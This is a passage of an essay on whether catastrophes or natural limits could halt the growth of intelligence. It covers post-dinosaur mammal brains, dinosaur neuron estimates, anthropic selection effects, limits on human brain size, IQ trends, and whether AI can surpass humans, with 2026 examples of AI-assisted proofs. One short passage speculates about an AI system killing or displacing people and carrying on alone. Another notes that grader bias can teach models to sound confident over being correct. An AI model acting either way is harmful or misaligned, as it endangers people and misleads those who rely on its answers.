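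An earlier analysis had instead found that relative brain size increased after the extinction, but it did not directly include any Paleocene fossils. Bertrand and colleagues included such fossils, and their result held up when they varied the body-mass estimates and the family tree. They are less sure how much of it the asteroid caused. Brains and bodies began to evolve much faster around the origin of placental mammals, the group that includes nearly all living mammals, and this may have happened before the impact.

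Tseng, Li and Ting (2026), in *Brawn before bite in endemic Asian eutherian mammals after the end-Cretaceous extinction*, found a related pattern in 200 teeth from 37 Paleocene species in China. The teeth were large and varied in size early in the epoch, while the main changes in their shape came later. Intelligence can't be inferred from teeth, but most of the known sites are in North America, and this study suggests that size came first elsewhere too.

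Brains use a lot of energy, which is a serious drawback when food is scarce. The University of Edinburgh's *Mammals put brawn before brains after dinosaurs died out* (2022) reports the research team's view that large brains would probably have made it harder for early placental mammals to survive the chaos after the asteroid impact.

A more recent wave of extinctions had the opposite bias. Many large mammals disappeared during the past hundred thousand years or so, and researchers usually blame human hunters or a changing climate. In *Small brains predisposed Late Quaternary mammals to extinction*, Dembitzer, Castiglione and colleagues (2022) compared 50 of the lost species with 291 living ones. The survivors' brains were 53 per cent larger on average, after allowing for body size. A flexible animal may learn to avoid hunters or find new food, but learning can't save it when there is hardly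 any food. The effect of a catastrophe on intelligence therefore depends on how it kills animals.

### Obstacle, accelerator or reshuffle?

The asteroid that killed the dinosaurs could have set back the growth of intelligence, if dinosaurs were on their way to high intelligence. It could have sped up that growth, if dinosaurs were holding mammals back. Or it could have changed which lineages grew more intelligent without much changing the outcome.

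Russell did more than anyone to popularise the idea that dinosaurs were evolving towards human-like intelligence. In 1982 he and the artist Ron Séguin published the dinosauroid, a model of what a troodontid might have become if the asteroid had missed. Troodontids were small, bird-like dinosaurs with unusually large brains for their size. The dinosauroid stood 1.35 metres tall and looked like a green-skinned person, with an upright body, a large head and grasping hands. Russell had discussed big-brained dinosaurs with Carl Sagan in the 1970s, and he used the idea to promote discussion of intelligent life on other planets.

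Other palaeontologists were mostly unimpressed. Darren Naish argues in TetZoo's *Humanoid Dinosaurs Revisited Again* that the descendants of troodontids would have looked more like ground hornbills or large hawks. People have flat feet, short faces and broad chests because they descend from primates that already had such features. Naish also suspects, though he admits he is speculating, that Russell had religious reasons for believing that evolution was bound to produce something human-shaped.

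These objections are convincing about the dinosauroid's body, but they do not settle how intelligent it could have been. An animal shaped like a hornbill could still be very clever. Some dinosaurs survived as birds, and crows and parrots are among the most intelligent animals, so this branch of the dinosaurs could produce high intelligence. But birds have not produced technology in the 66 million years since the extinction, so they give little support to the idea that troodontids would have.

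How much the asteroid destroyed also depends on how intelligent dinosaurs already were. In *Theropod dinosaurs had primate-like numbers of telencephalic neurons*, the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel (2022) argued that *Tyrannosaurus rex* had about as many neurons as a baboon in the telencephalon, the part of the brain most involved in complex behaviour. Brain tissue rarely fossilises, so she estimated brain size from the skull and then applied the relationship between brain size and neuron number in living birds. Her estimate was 3.3 billion neurons (Kreier, 2024, *How smart was T. rex?*).

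The following year, Caspar, Gutiérrez‐Ibáñez and colleagues disputed both steps in an article also called *How smart was T. rex?*. A bird's brain nearly fills its braincase, but a crocodile's floats in fluid and fills less than half of its braincase. If the dinosaur's brain was more like a crocodile's, the estimate falls to 1.2 billion neurons. Reptiles also pack neurons less densely than birds do, and using a reptile's density lowers the estimate to between 245 and 360 million. Herculano-Houzel replied that she had allowed for the space around the brain, and that her critics had skewed the comparison by including distantly related birds such as penguins and pelicans.

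A third team, in *Phylogenetically informed predictions outperform predictive equations in real and simulated data*, used a method that accounts for the dinosaur's place in the family tree. The team estimated that *T. rex* had about 378 million neurons if it followed the reptile pattern, with a plausible range from about 100 million to 1.3 billion. They found that most of the disagreement came from the choice between the bird and reptile patterns, and that no method could determine which was right.

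Even an exact neuron count would leave the intelligence of *T. rex* uncertain. It had a huge body to move and a large area of the brain devoted to smell, and both would have used many neurons. Caspar, Gutiérrez‐Ibáñez and colleagues (2025) note in *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues* that they and a more recent group of critics agree that neuron counts for dinosaurs are too unreliable to judge how well the animals could think. There is therefore no good evidence that the asteroid destroyed primate-like minds, though nobody can rule it out.

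The extinction of the dinosaurs may have sped up the growth of intelligence. Mammals stayed small for as long as dinosaurs were around, and all the mammals with very large brains evolved afterwards. The extinction was also followed by the spread of tropical rainforest, where most primates live today. But removing the dinosaurs did not by itself make mammals more intelligent. For the first ten million years after the extinction, mammals' brains were smaller relative to their bodies than before, and their relative brain size rose only when competition returned.

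The evidence best fits the view that the asteroid impact reshuffled the lineages and delayed the growth of intelligence for a long time. This explains why Russell's record could keep rising while early placental mammals fell back, and why several groups of mammals then gained larger brains separately. Nobody can test this explanation properly, because we can't compare our Earth with one that the asteroid missed. Growth also resumed under two conditions that the growth claim doesn't include, since many lineages survived and the surviving animals again benefited from larger brains.

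### Could anyone look back on a total stop?

The observation selection effect in Brandon Carter's argument about hard steps also applies to catastrophes. Observers will never find that a past catastrophe permanently ended the growth of intelligence, however likely that was.

Suppose a million planets with animals each suffer five great catastrophes. If each catastrophe has a 90 per cent chance of ending the growth of intelligence for good, only about ten planets will come through all five. If the chance is 1 per cent, about 951,000 will. In either case, observers on the surviving planets will look back on five catastrophes, none of which ended the growth of intelligence. Those on the ten planets might well conclude, quite wrongly, that this growth is very hard to stop.

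*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that the same effect distorts estimates of how often catastrophes happen. If a kind of event usually destroys observers or prevents them from evolving, the survivors will find few such events in their past and underestimate the danger.

*Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* sets out a simple model of this. Let *P* be the chance that a catastrophe happens, and *Q* the chance that it still leaves a path to observers like us. The share of planets with observers on which the catastrophe happened is then

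PQ ÷ (1 − P + PQ)

Suppose the probability of a catastrophe, *P*, is 0.5, and the probability that a planet has observers after suffering one, *Q*, is 0.1. Out of 1,000 planets, 500 escape the catastrophe and all of them end up with observers. The other 500 suffer it, and only 50 of them end up with observers. Of the 550 planets with observers, 50 have the catastrophe in their past, or about 9 per cent, although the true risk was 50 per cent.

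The philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, agrees that we could never discover that a catastrophe had wiped out all life, but denies that this creates a selection bias when we estimate risks from the historical record. A forum post, *Against Anthropic Shadow*, also concludes that simply counting past catastrophes is probably sound, though its author admits that many clever people disagree.

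What we can infer about *P* from our past depends on whether our own existence counts as evidence. Suppose that we find no catastrophe in our past and want to know whether *P* was 50 or 10 per cent, with *Q* still at 0.1. If *P* was 50 per cent, 500 planets in every 1,000 have observers who find no catastrophe in their past. If it was 10 per cent, 900 do. Someone who counts planets this way should favour the lower risk by nine to five. They would reach the same conclusion if catastrophes never killed anyone, so this way of counting removes the bias.

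Someone who takes it as given that observers exist will instead ask what share of observers have a clean record. That share is 91 per cent if the risk was high and 99 per cent if it was low, so a clean record is almost no evidence of which is true. The planet-counting method, which resembles the self-indication assumption, treats our existence as evidence that the world is fairly safe.

Astronomers can estimate how often asteroids hit Earth without settling the dispute. They can count the asteroids in orbit and the craters on the Moon, which would be there whether or not anyone had survived on Earth. No comparable record exists of how often catastrophes permanently end the growth of intelligence.

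Even without a selection effect, the argument from the history of life is weak here, because surviving five mass extinctions can't show that the danger was small. If each extinction had a one in eight chance of ending the growth of intelligence for good, growth would still have had a slightly better than even chance of surviving all five.

### What could a catastrophe do now?

A setback that looks brief in the fossil record could last longer than human civilisation has existed. Relative brain size in early placental mammals took about ten million years to recover and then grow, while people have farmed for only about ten thousand years. A war that delayed AI by a thousand years would be one of Chalmers's defeaters, but it would not affect the claim that intelligence will eventually keep growing. Only a permanent end to this growth would show that a counterforce had been strong enough to stop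 it.

Natural disasters are unlikely to cause either in the near future. *Extinction of the human species* cites estimates that eruptions on the scale of Toba, which erupted in Indonesia 74,000 years ago, happen once every 60,000 to 6 million years. The chance in any one century is therefore between about 1 in 600 and 1 in 60,000. Researchers once thought Toba nearly wiped out our species, but more recent evidence suggests it did not. Vast lava flows like those linked to three of the five mass extinctions come only every 20 to 30 million years. Another asteroid impact like the one in Mexico might kill everyone, although some researchers think a few human populations would survive.

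AI is more fragile than animal intelligence in one respect, because it has fewer independent lines of development. Brains evolved in many lineages at once. If a catastrophe has a 75 per cent chance of killing each lineage, and their fates are independent, the chance that it kills all of 20 large-brained lineages is about 0.3 per cent, compared with 75 per cent if there is only one. Real lineages share some weaknesses, so the true difference would be smaller. AI development is closer to the single-lineage case, since one company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes most of the world's most advanced chips and depends on machines from one Dutch supplier, ASML. A disaster could halt production for years even if nearly everyone survived.

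But unlike an extinct species, a destroyed factory can be rebuilt. Engineers elsewhere have much of the necessary knowledge, and existing chips would keep working for some time. Losing one site or company would therefore only delay growth. Growth would end permanently only if the world lost both the knowledge and the wider economy that supports it, and never recovered them.

A large nuclear war is a more plausible way to get close to this. Burning cities would send soot into the stratosphere, as the burning rock did after the asteroid. A common worst-case estimate for a war between the United States and Russia is about 150 million tonnes of soot, though some modellers think far less would rise that high. That amount falls in the second row of Kaiho and Oshima's table, with 4 to 8 °C of cooling, which they consider too little for a mass extinction. It would still ruin harvests across much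 of the world, and famine could kill far more people than the bombs. Humanity would probably survive, but an industry that needs stable electricity, very pure chemicals and suppliers on several continents would probably shut down for decades or longer.

Pandemics kill people but leave machines and libraries intact. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's population in the mid-14th century, and about a hundred years later Europeans were printing books with movable type. Modern technology may recover less easily, because it depends on many small groups of specialists whose skills are hard to learn from documents. An engineered disease could be deadlier than any natural one, because its makers could combine traits that rarely occur together in nature, such as a long infectious period without symptoms and a very high death rate.

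How long such a collapse lasted would depend on whether the survivors could industrialise again. People in several parts of the world invented farming independently, which suggests that it would return. Industrialisation began only once and then spread, so nobody knows how likely it was. Survivors would find oil and coal harder to reach than people did in the 18th century, but they would have books, large amounts of refined metal and the knowledge that machines such as computers are possible. A delay of centuries seems more likely than a permanent end, but no society has had to recover from a worldwide industrial collapse.

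Even human extinction might not end the growth of intelligence in animals. The University of Arizona page suggests that dolphins, protected by the sea, might survive another great impact better than we would, and that brain size might then keep growing without us. But dolphins can't build computers, so growth through engineering would stop unless another species took it up.

Disasters caused by AI are different because the growth of intelligence would itself lead to the setback. More capable systems could help someone make a biological weapon or disable a power grid, and the damage could set back the AI industry. A smaller accident might also have a lasting effect if it led governments to restrict AI research.

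An AI system that killed or displaced people would not necessarily stop the growth of intelligence. Machines might continue it, as mammals did after the dinosaurs died out. To do so, they would have to run the mines, power stations and chip factories without human help. If the machines killed the people who do this work before they could do it themselves, their hardware would eventually fail and they could not replace it.

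## Why did brains stop growing at the human level?

Growth can also end without a catastrophe. Our ancestors' brains tripled in size within about two million years and then levelled off, and no asteroid or eruption explains why. If a built-in limit was the cause, brain growth stopped on its own at the human level, which is not a natural stopping place according to the growth claim.

### Two million years of growth

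*When and Why Did Human Brains Decrease in Size?* (DeSilva, Traniello and colleagues, 2021) compiles the volumes of 985 skulls of humans, their extinct relatives and earlier apes. Brains stayed close to 450 cubic centimetres (cc) from 3.5 to 2 million years ago. Growth sped up about 2.1 million years ago, to a rate that would double brain size in about 860,000 years. About 1.5 million years ago, it slowed to a doubling every 1.6 million years.

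In the table, the volumes for *Australopithecus* and the two small-brained species come from *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*, and those for *Homo habilis* and *Homo erectus* come from *Correlates of Vocal Tract Evolution in Late Pliocene and Pleistocene Hominins*. The rest come from *Human brains have shrunk* (DeSilva, Fannin and colleagues, 2023).

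| Species | Approximate date | Brain volume (cc) |
|---|---|---|
| *Australopithecus* | 3.5–2 million years ago | 450 |
| *Homo habilis* | 2.4–1.6 million years ago | 500–750 |
| *Homo erectus* (later populations) | from under 2 million years ago | 900–1,150 |
| *Homo naledi* | 300,000 years ago | 465–610 |
| *Homo floresiensis* | 100,000–50,000 years ago | 430 |
| Later Neanderthals | after 115,000 years ago | 1,459 |
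| *Homo sapiens*, early | 300,000–11,700 years ago | 1,458 |
| *Homo sapiens*, today | present | 1,300–1,350 |

*Endocranial volumes and human evolution* (Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Herve, 2023) describes brain growth in *Homo* as episodic and irregular, and finds it in at least three separate lineages. *Homo floresiensis* had a brain about as big as a chimpanzee's but made sophisticated tools.

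In our own species, 136 skulls from before the end of the last ice age show no trend in brain size over almost 300,000 years. At the rate estimated for the period since 1.5 million years ago, brains would have grown by about 14 per cent in that time. But Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, found that brains grew within each species, and faster in later species, including ours. They used 285 skulls and a method that allows for body mass, family relationships and uncertain dates. The plateau may therefore have begun later than the simple averages suggest.

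### Have human brains shrunk?

DeSilva and colleagues also found that brains began to shrink about 3,000 years ago, at a rate that implies a loss of roughly 11 per cent since then. Villmoare and Grabowski (2022), in *Did the transition to complex societies in the Holocene drive a reduction*, objected that more than half of the skulls came from the last hundred years and only 23 from the crucial period between 5,000 and 1,000 years ago. They averaged the skulls by century so that each century counted equally, however many skulls it had. With this method, the decrease disappeared and brain size looked stable over 300,000 years.

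*Human brains have shrunk* replied that this averaging can give one odd skull from a period with few skulls as much weight as hundreds from a period with many. DeSilva and colleagues corrected their data, added a few skulls from the period that had few, and again found a loss, of 100 to 150 cc. They also listed 19 earlier studies that reported a decrease, by 8.5 per cent on average. Smaller bodies explain little of the loss, since the drop of about 5 kilograms in body weight should have reduced brain volume by only 22 cc.

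Brains seem to have shrunk somewhat since the ice age, because researchers have found a decrease in many separate collections. The date of 3,000 years ago is much less certain. The decrease also need not be genetic. *Trends in Intracranial and Cerebral Volumes of Framingham Heart Study Participants* reports that the space inside the skull averaged 1,234 millilitres in Americans born in the 1930s and 1,321 in those born in the 1970s. Genes can't spread that fast, so the likely causes are better childhood health and food. Worse diets and more disease could likewise have made early farmers' brains smaller.

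### What a bigger brain costs

The brain makes up 2 per cent of a person's weight but uses 20 per cent of the energy the body burns at rest, and 65 per cent in newborns, according to Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius*, by the science writer Douglas Fox. Other great apes spend about 9 per cent of their energy on their brains, and some have to feed for up to eight hours a day. Herculano-Houzel thinks our ancestors could get enough energy for bigger brains only because they learned to cook, which makes food easier to digest. But Fox puts the start of cooking at about 1.5 million years ago, 600,000 years after brain growth had taken off.

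A bigger brain also needs more wiring. If every unit in a network has its own line to every other unit, *n* units need *n*(*n* − 1) lines, so 100 units need 9,900 and 200 need 39,800. Brains avoid most of this wiring by connecting neurons mainly to their neighbours, but wiring still takes up a growing share of the space as brains get bigger. Hofman (2014), in *Evolution of the human brain*, puts the share of white matter, which consists of long nerve fibres, at 9 per cent in pygmy marmosets and 35 per cent in humans, and predicts about half in a primate with a 3,000 cc brain.

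Longer fibres also delay signals, which take over 100 times as long to cross an elephant's brain as a honeybee's. Thicker fibres are faster, but to carry signals twice as fast, a fibre must be about four times as wide, which takes about four times the energy and sixteen times the space. A fatty coating called myelin also speeds up signals, and the fastest fibres carry them across the cortex in 1 to 5 milliseconds, but these fibres are also the bulkiest.

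Smaller neurons, packed more closely together, would shorten the distances signals travel, but noise limits how small they can be. A neuron fires when protein gates in its membrane, called ion channels, let charged particles through, and heat alone can open a channel. One channel opening this way has no effect in a thick fibre but can set off a false signal in a very thin one.

Faisal and Laughlin (2007) simulated this effect in *Stochastic Simulations on the Reliability of Action Potential Propagation in Thin Axons*. A fibre 200 nanometres (billionths of a metre) wide produced about one false signal per second. The timing of its real signals also drifted, and within two millimetres they had lost about a quarter of their information. Below 80 to 100 nanometres, false signals become frequent enough to disrupt communication. Fox quotes Laughlin as putting the threshold higher, at 150 to 200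 nanometres. Many local fibres in the cortex are about 300 nanometres wide, so evolution could thin them a little, but they would then make more errors.

Heat is less of an obstacle to larger brains than one might expect. The brain gives off about 15 watts, roughly as much as a bright LED bulb, and the blood carries this heat away. Hofman cites an estimate that neither heat nor energy supply would limit the brain until it was at least ten times its present size. That estimate covers only what a body could support in principle, not whether an ancient forager could have found enough food.

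Birth seems to limit brain size, since a baby's head has to fit through a pelvis adapted to walking upright. Hofman doubts that this limit is decisive, because more of the brain's growth can take place after birth. But growth after birth lengthens childhood, so parents must feed and protect each child for longer, and the child starts a family later. *Why did the human brain size evolve?* (González-Forero and Gómez-Robles, 2025) reports that chimpanzees reach adult brain size between two and five years old. In humans, older studies put the age at five to seven, and recent brain scans put it at about twelve.

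These drawbacks still leave some room for growth. Hofman calculates that a brain built like ours would reach its greatest processing capacity at about 3,500 cc, two to three times its present size. He also cites a model in which the best size is about twice today's, but today's brain already achieves 70 to 80 per cent of the maximum. These figures are rough. Hofman bases his own on the size at which the parts of the brain outside the cortex would start to shrink, which is an indirect measure of processing capacity.

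Both estimates also assume that the brain's design stays the same, and primates show how much changing it can matter. Rodent neurons get bigger as brains do, while most primate neurons stay small. A human brain holds 86 billion neurons in 1.4 kilograms, and a rodent brain with that many would weigh 45 kilograms. In Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence*, an earlier version of Fox's article, Laughlin doubts that brains face a hard limit like the speed of light and expects diminishing returns instead.

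Physics may not fully explain brain size in other mammals either. Venditti and colleagues found that neither wiring nor metabolic rate explained why brain size rises more slowly with body size among large mammals.

### When a bigger brain stops paying for itself

Natural selection favours animals that leave more surviving offspring, whether or not they are more intelligent. Suppose that another 50 cc of brain would make a forager good enough at finding food to raise 2 per cent more children, but that the extra food and longer childhood it required would cost 3 per cent. Selection would then favour the smaller brain, even though the larger one was cleverer. If *B*(*x*) is the benefit of a brain of size *x* and *C*(*x*) is its cost, both measured in surviving offspring, selection favours growth only as long as

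*B*′(*x*) > *C*′(*x*)

where the dashes mean the benefit and cost of a little more brain. Growth stops when the two are equal, which can happen far below the size at which processing capacity peaks. The stopping point can also move. Cooking would have raised it by making energy cheaper.

This explanation is plausible but hard to test, because nobody can measure what an extra 50 cc of brain did for people 200,000 years ago. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles discuss a model that complicates it, in which selection acts only on fertility and brains evolve to be larger because their growth is developmentally linked to fertility. The brain's demands on the body still affect how large it becomes, but by shaping development rather than by directly reducing fitness. The model reproduces the adult brain and body sizes of six species of *Homo*, but the modellers chose some of its settings to match those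 sizes, which weakens the support this provides.

Miles (2024), in *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets*, thinks the stability of groups sets two ceilings on natural intelligence. The first holds back other animals. Cleverer animals are better at cheating one another, so they can cooperate only in small groups, which can't support the division of labour that advanced thought requires. Chimpanzees, for example, rarely live in groups of more than a hundred. Humans got past this ceiling with language and shared ideas, which hold together groups of millions. He places the second ceiling at the human level, because culture then took over from natural selection and nothing was left to make us smarter. He infers that intelligent aliens would have an average IQ of about 100.

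The evidence for the first ceiling is mixed at best. *Shrunken Social Brains?* describes a widely held, nearly opposite view, that living in larger groups favoured larger brains in primates, but adds that diet seems to predict their brain size better. The second ceiling depends on a mistake about selection, which continues wherever inherited differences affect how many children people have. Culture can even strengthen selection. After people began keeping dairy animals, the ability to digest milk as an adult spread through several populations.

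Brains have also had little time to respond to civilisation. At the fastest growth rate in DeSilva and colleagues' data, they would grow by less than 1 per cent, or about 11 cc, in 10,000 years. So even if selection now favoured larger brains, nobody could yet see the effect in skulls.

### Growth outside the skull

Human abilities kept growing after brains stopped. *Neuro-hormonal Regulation Is a Better Indicator of Human Cognitive Abilities* points out that culture and technology advanced over the past 10,000 years while the average brain shrank by about 10 per cent.

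Language lets people learn from others' experience as well as their own. Writing preserves more than anyone can remember and carries it to people who never meet the writer. With enough stored knowledge and enough people, individuals can specialise, and institutions such as universities and scientific journals can train successors and catch mistakes. Groups of people make billions of computer chips, even though no one person knows every step, from mining the materials to designing the circuits.

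DeSilva and colleagues suggest that shared knowledge is also why brains shrank. They draw on ants, whose colonies make decisions that no single ant could make, and argue that people who can rely on others' knowledge need smaller brains. The model of González-Forero and Gómez-Robles gives this some support, because it predicts smaller brains when peers cooperate. But Villmoare and Grabowski note that complex societies arose at different times in different places. If the hypothesis is right, brains should have shrunk at different times too, and there are too few skulls to check. Most people also could not read until the past two centuries, so they could not draw on written knowledge directly.

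In groups of people, too, the number of possible connections grows faster than the number of members. Ten people form 45 pairs, and a thousand people form 499,500, so members of a large organisation can't all consult one another. Organisations deal with this much as brains do, by dividing into parts, such as departments, with relatively few links between them.

Defenders of the growth claim can fairly say that growth moved from brains to culture and may move again, to machines. But a plateau in one medium does not guarantee growth in another. The brains of *Australopithecus* stayed the same size for about 1.5 million years, and no culture comparable to ours arose in that time.

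### The rise and fall of IQ scores

Culture and living conditions also affect how well individuals do on tests of reasoning. An IQ of 100 is by definition the average for a person's age group, so test publishers reset the scale as performance changes. In the 1980s the political scientist James Flynn drew attention to how much performance had improved between resettings. In many countries scores rose by about three points a decade during the 20th century. At that rate, an average person from 1900 would score only about 70 by the standards of 2000. Most people in 1900 were not intellectually disabled, however. The gains were largest on abstract puzzles and much smaller on vocabulary and arithmetic, so they probably reflect particular skills more than a general rise in intelligence.

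The rise in IQ scores was too fast for genetic change to explain. The usual explanations are better nutrition, less childhood disease, smaller families and more schooling, and the evidence is best for schooling. Norway raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine, and municipalities made the change at different times. Researchers compared the municipalities and estimated that an extra year of school raised men's IQ at about age 19 by 3.7 points.

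Scores have since fallen in several countries, including Norway, Denmark and Finland. In Norway they peaked among men born in the mid-1970s. The economists Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg compared Norwegian brothers and found both the rise and the fall within families. Because brothers have the same parents, the main cause can't have been immigration or larger families among parents with lower scores, as some people had suggested. Something in the environment must have changed, but researchers don't know what. They have suggested changes in schools, less reading and more screen time.

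Better food and more schooling bring smaller gains once nearly everyone is well fed and in school, so it makes sense that test scores stopped rising. For scores to fall, either conditions for learning must have got worse, or the tests must have become a poorer match for the skills people now practise.

### Which limits apply only to brains?

Some of the brain's limits come from living bodies and would not affect a thinking system built differently. Others apply more generally. Fox notes, for example, that computer chips also face the trade-off between energy and noise, because smaller transistors are easier to disturb.

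| Limit | In brains | In any thinking system |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | An animal has to find and digest the food | Computation needs some source of energy |
| Delay | Nerve fibres carry signals slowly | No signal can travel faster than light |
| Noise | Stray ion channels set off false signals in thin fibres | Small, low-energy parts are prone to error |
| Heat | The blood has to carry it away | The system has to shed the heat it produces |
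| Wiring | Fibres must fit inside a skull | Connections can multiply faster than parts |
| Birth and childhood | The head must fit through the pelvis, and parents must support the child | No general counterpart |
| Redesign | Evolution can only modify inherited designs, and each change must pay for itself in offspring | No general counterpart |

The limits in the middle column probably did most to stop the brain's growth. Human brains stopped growing at less than half the size at which Hofman expects processing capacity to peak, so the burden of feeding and raising large-brained children is a more likely cause than the physics of computation. The general limits mean that more intelligence will always require more resources of some kind, but how much a system can achieve before it needs too many depends on what it is made of and who supplies them.

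## Is there any reason for machines to stop at the human level?

The limits that probably did most to stop human brains from growing were the size of the birth canal and the long childhood that parents must support, and neither applies to machines. If AI levelled off near the human level, the cause would have to be something else. Perhaps nothing much more intelligent than a person is possible, or people cannot build it. Or perhaps the way engineers now train AI keeps it close to human abilities.

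### Is anything above us possible?

Kelly, the technology writer, asked how we know that humans are not already at the maximum level of intelligence. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had reached the upper limit so recently. It would also be quite a coincidence if the first animal able to ask the question were the best thinker that physics allows. This is only a judgement about plausibility, but chess supports it, because programs play far better than the best human.

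Human intelligence could also be a local maximum, meaning that every small change to a mind like ours would make it worse, even though very different minds would be better. A climber in fog who only steps uphill gets stuck in the same way, stopping at the top of the nearest hill even if there is a mountain across the valley. Chalmers gives two reasons to doubt that this would stop engineers. First, minds can differ in an enormous number of ways, and a mind is a local maximum only if none of the possible small changes would improve it. If each of 20 possible changes had an even chance of being an improvement, the chance that none of them was would be about one in a million. (Evolution has already made many of the available improvements, so the real chance is higher.) Second, engineers can go straight to a very different design that looks promising, while evolution can reach one only if every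 animal along the way survives.

*Plenty of Room Above Us*, a chapter of an online book, lists advantages that machines have over brains. Nerve fibres carry signals at 75 metres per second at most, while machines can send them at the speed of light, about four million times as fast. Neurons are so slow that the brain can't quickly do any calculation that needs more than about a hundred steps in a row. A computer can fill a building, and engineers can rewrite and copy its programs. A company that has trained one good model can run thousands of copies, whereas each human expert needs decades of training.

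Current AI doesn't have all of these advantages in full. For example, engineers can change any of the billions of numbers inside a language model, but they mostly don't know which ones to change. Chalmers counts speed separately from intelligence, since a fast thinker may still think badly. But even if the quality of machines' thinking stopped improving, they could still get more done by running faster and in more copies. A machine as good as a competent engineer but 50 times as fast would finish a year's work in about a week.

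### Babies, brain emulations and extendible methods

Even if better minds are possible, people might not be able to make them. Chalmers says this depends on whether their method of making minds is extendible, meaning easy to improve. He points out that having children, the usual way to make human-level intelligence, is not obviously extendible, because parents who got better at conceiving would not have more intelligent children.

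Brain emulation, a detailed computer simulation of a brain, has a similar problem. A crude simulation would work badly, so greater accuracy would at first make it more intelligent. But once the simulation behaved like the original brain, further accuracy would make it no more intelligent. If emulation were the only route to AI, the human level would be a natural stopping place. Chalmers thinks that even then, emulated researchers running on fast computers might soon discover a method that went beyond the human level.

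He expects ordinary programs, artificial evolution and machine learning to be extendible. In machine learning, engineers build a system that adjusts itself in response to examples or rewards. They can then improve the learning procedure, use more computing power or train the system for longer. Companies did all three between one generation of language models and the next.

Builders don't have to fully understand a skill to build a machine that has it, so they may be able to build one more intelligent than themselves. None of Deep Blue's programmers could have beaten Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion it defeated in 1997, but they knew how to make a computer search through positions very quickly. Builders of a learning system need to understand even less of the finished skill, because they design only the learning process. There may be some limit to what people can build, but Chalmers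 sees little reason to expect it to fall exactly at the builders' own level of intelligence.

But part of today's training resembles brain emulation. Language models first learn to predict the next word in text that people wrote, and a perfect predictor of that text would seem to be a perfect imitation of its writers. If training consisted only of this, improving it might stop making models more capable at about the human level.

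### Can a machine outgrow its teachers?

Imitation alone could take a machine beyond any single person. Human text comes from chemists, lawyers, programmers and historians, and nobody is an expert in all their fields. Predicting text can also be harder than writing it. A scientist reporting the result of an experiment only has to read an instrument, but a model predicting that result has to work it out.

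More importantly, engineers no longer rely on imitation alone. In reinforcement learning, a system tries things and receives a reward when they work, so it can discover methods that no person has shown it. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) describes an example. In May 2017, the program AlphaGo beat the top-ranked human player of the board game Go. That October, its makers revealed a version that had learned only by playing against itself and that won 89 of 100 games against the May version.

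Mathematicians disagree about how far AI has gone beyond human ideas in their subject. In September 2026 an OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about whether the equations for fluid motion can break down. In El Mostrador's *La IA podría reescribir las matemáticas como las conocemos* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Antieau stresses that the model followed an approach others had been developing for years. Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford University thinks AI lets us prove more but doesn't widen the range of ideas we can explore.

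If Abouzaid is right, human text limits a machine's stock of ideas, but machines could still go well beyond the human level. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* (2026), the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating discusses an earlier OpenAI proof of a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. He found many of its ideas familiar, but thought people had perhaps lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to combine them. A machine that combines known ideas better than anyone alive is above the human level in that respect. At first glance, Keating thought the later proof of the full hypothesis was quite different.

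AI systems have also begun to learn from each other's discoveries. Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) describes how Anthropic's model Claude settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces. While working on it, Claude read a construction from a result OpenAI had published a month earlier, and nine days later it had a five-page proof. As machines add more to the literature, a smaller share of what they learn from will come from humans.

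Human grading might hold machines back even where human text does not. In one common kind of training, human graders compare pairs of answers, and engineers train the model to give the kind of answer the graders prefer. If the graders can't tell a brilliant answer from a good one, this training can't teach the model to give brilliant answers.

Judges can be reliable as a group even if each is only slightly better than chance, as long as their mistakes are independent. If each judge picks the better of two answers 55 per cent of the time, the majority verdict of 101 judges will be right about 84 per cent of the time, and that of 1,001 judges more than 99.9 per cent. But real judges share biases. If most of them prefer a confident answer to a correct one, adding judges makes the wrong verdict more likely, and the model learns to sound confident.

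Most people can also recognise a better joke than they could write. So where human judgement is the only measure, any limit is probably the best work people can recognise, which is somewhat better than the best they can produce.

In mathematics, machines can do most of the checking. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with Claude. He wrote it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) puts its length at about 17 million lines in 175,187 files. That is far too many for anyone to check by hand, but software confirmed the proof within a day.

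Alpöge had steered the project towards a promising approach, but by his own account Claude often "outpaced" him and made advances using mathematics he had not mastered. According to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Oxford mathematician James Maynard noted that no human yet fully understands the proof. People can therefore direct and verify work beyond them, at least in a subject with exact rules.

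People still have to make sure the computer has checked the right statement. For the invariant subspace proof, Anthropic acknowledges in its own files that no machine confirms that the Lean statement matches the one in the paper. In *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), Go Check Yourself traced the definitions in the Lean statement and found that they match the original problem. Checking the statement is a much smaller job than checking the proof, because it only requires understanding the question.

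Most work has no automatic checker like Lean. No program can check whether a business strategy is wise or a novel is good, and the effects of a new school policy may take ten years to appear. The case for a slowdown is much stronger in this kind of work, because a machine that learns by trial and error needs to know which attempts failed. But slow feedback is no reason to expect machines to stop at the human level. Human experts learn from the same slow feedback, and a machine could learn from thousands of cases at once, while a person sees only a few.

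### How long would AI stay within the human range?

AI could improve continuously and still take decades to get from the level of an average person to that of the best experts. Observers might mistake this slow progress for a plateau, so it matters how wide the range of human ability is.

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that the range of human intelligence is very narrow. We see a huge gap between a "village idiot" and Einstein, but on a scale that also includes mice, the two are very close together. Some people infer that AI will pass through the human range almost at once. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge said that computers will be as smart as people, "but only briefly."

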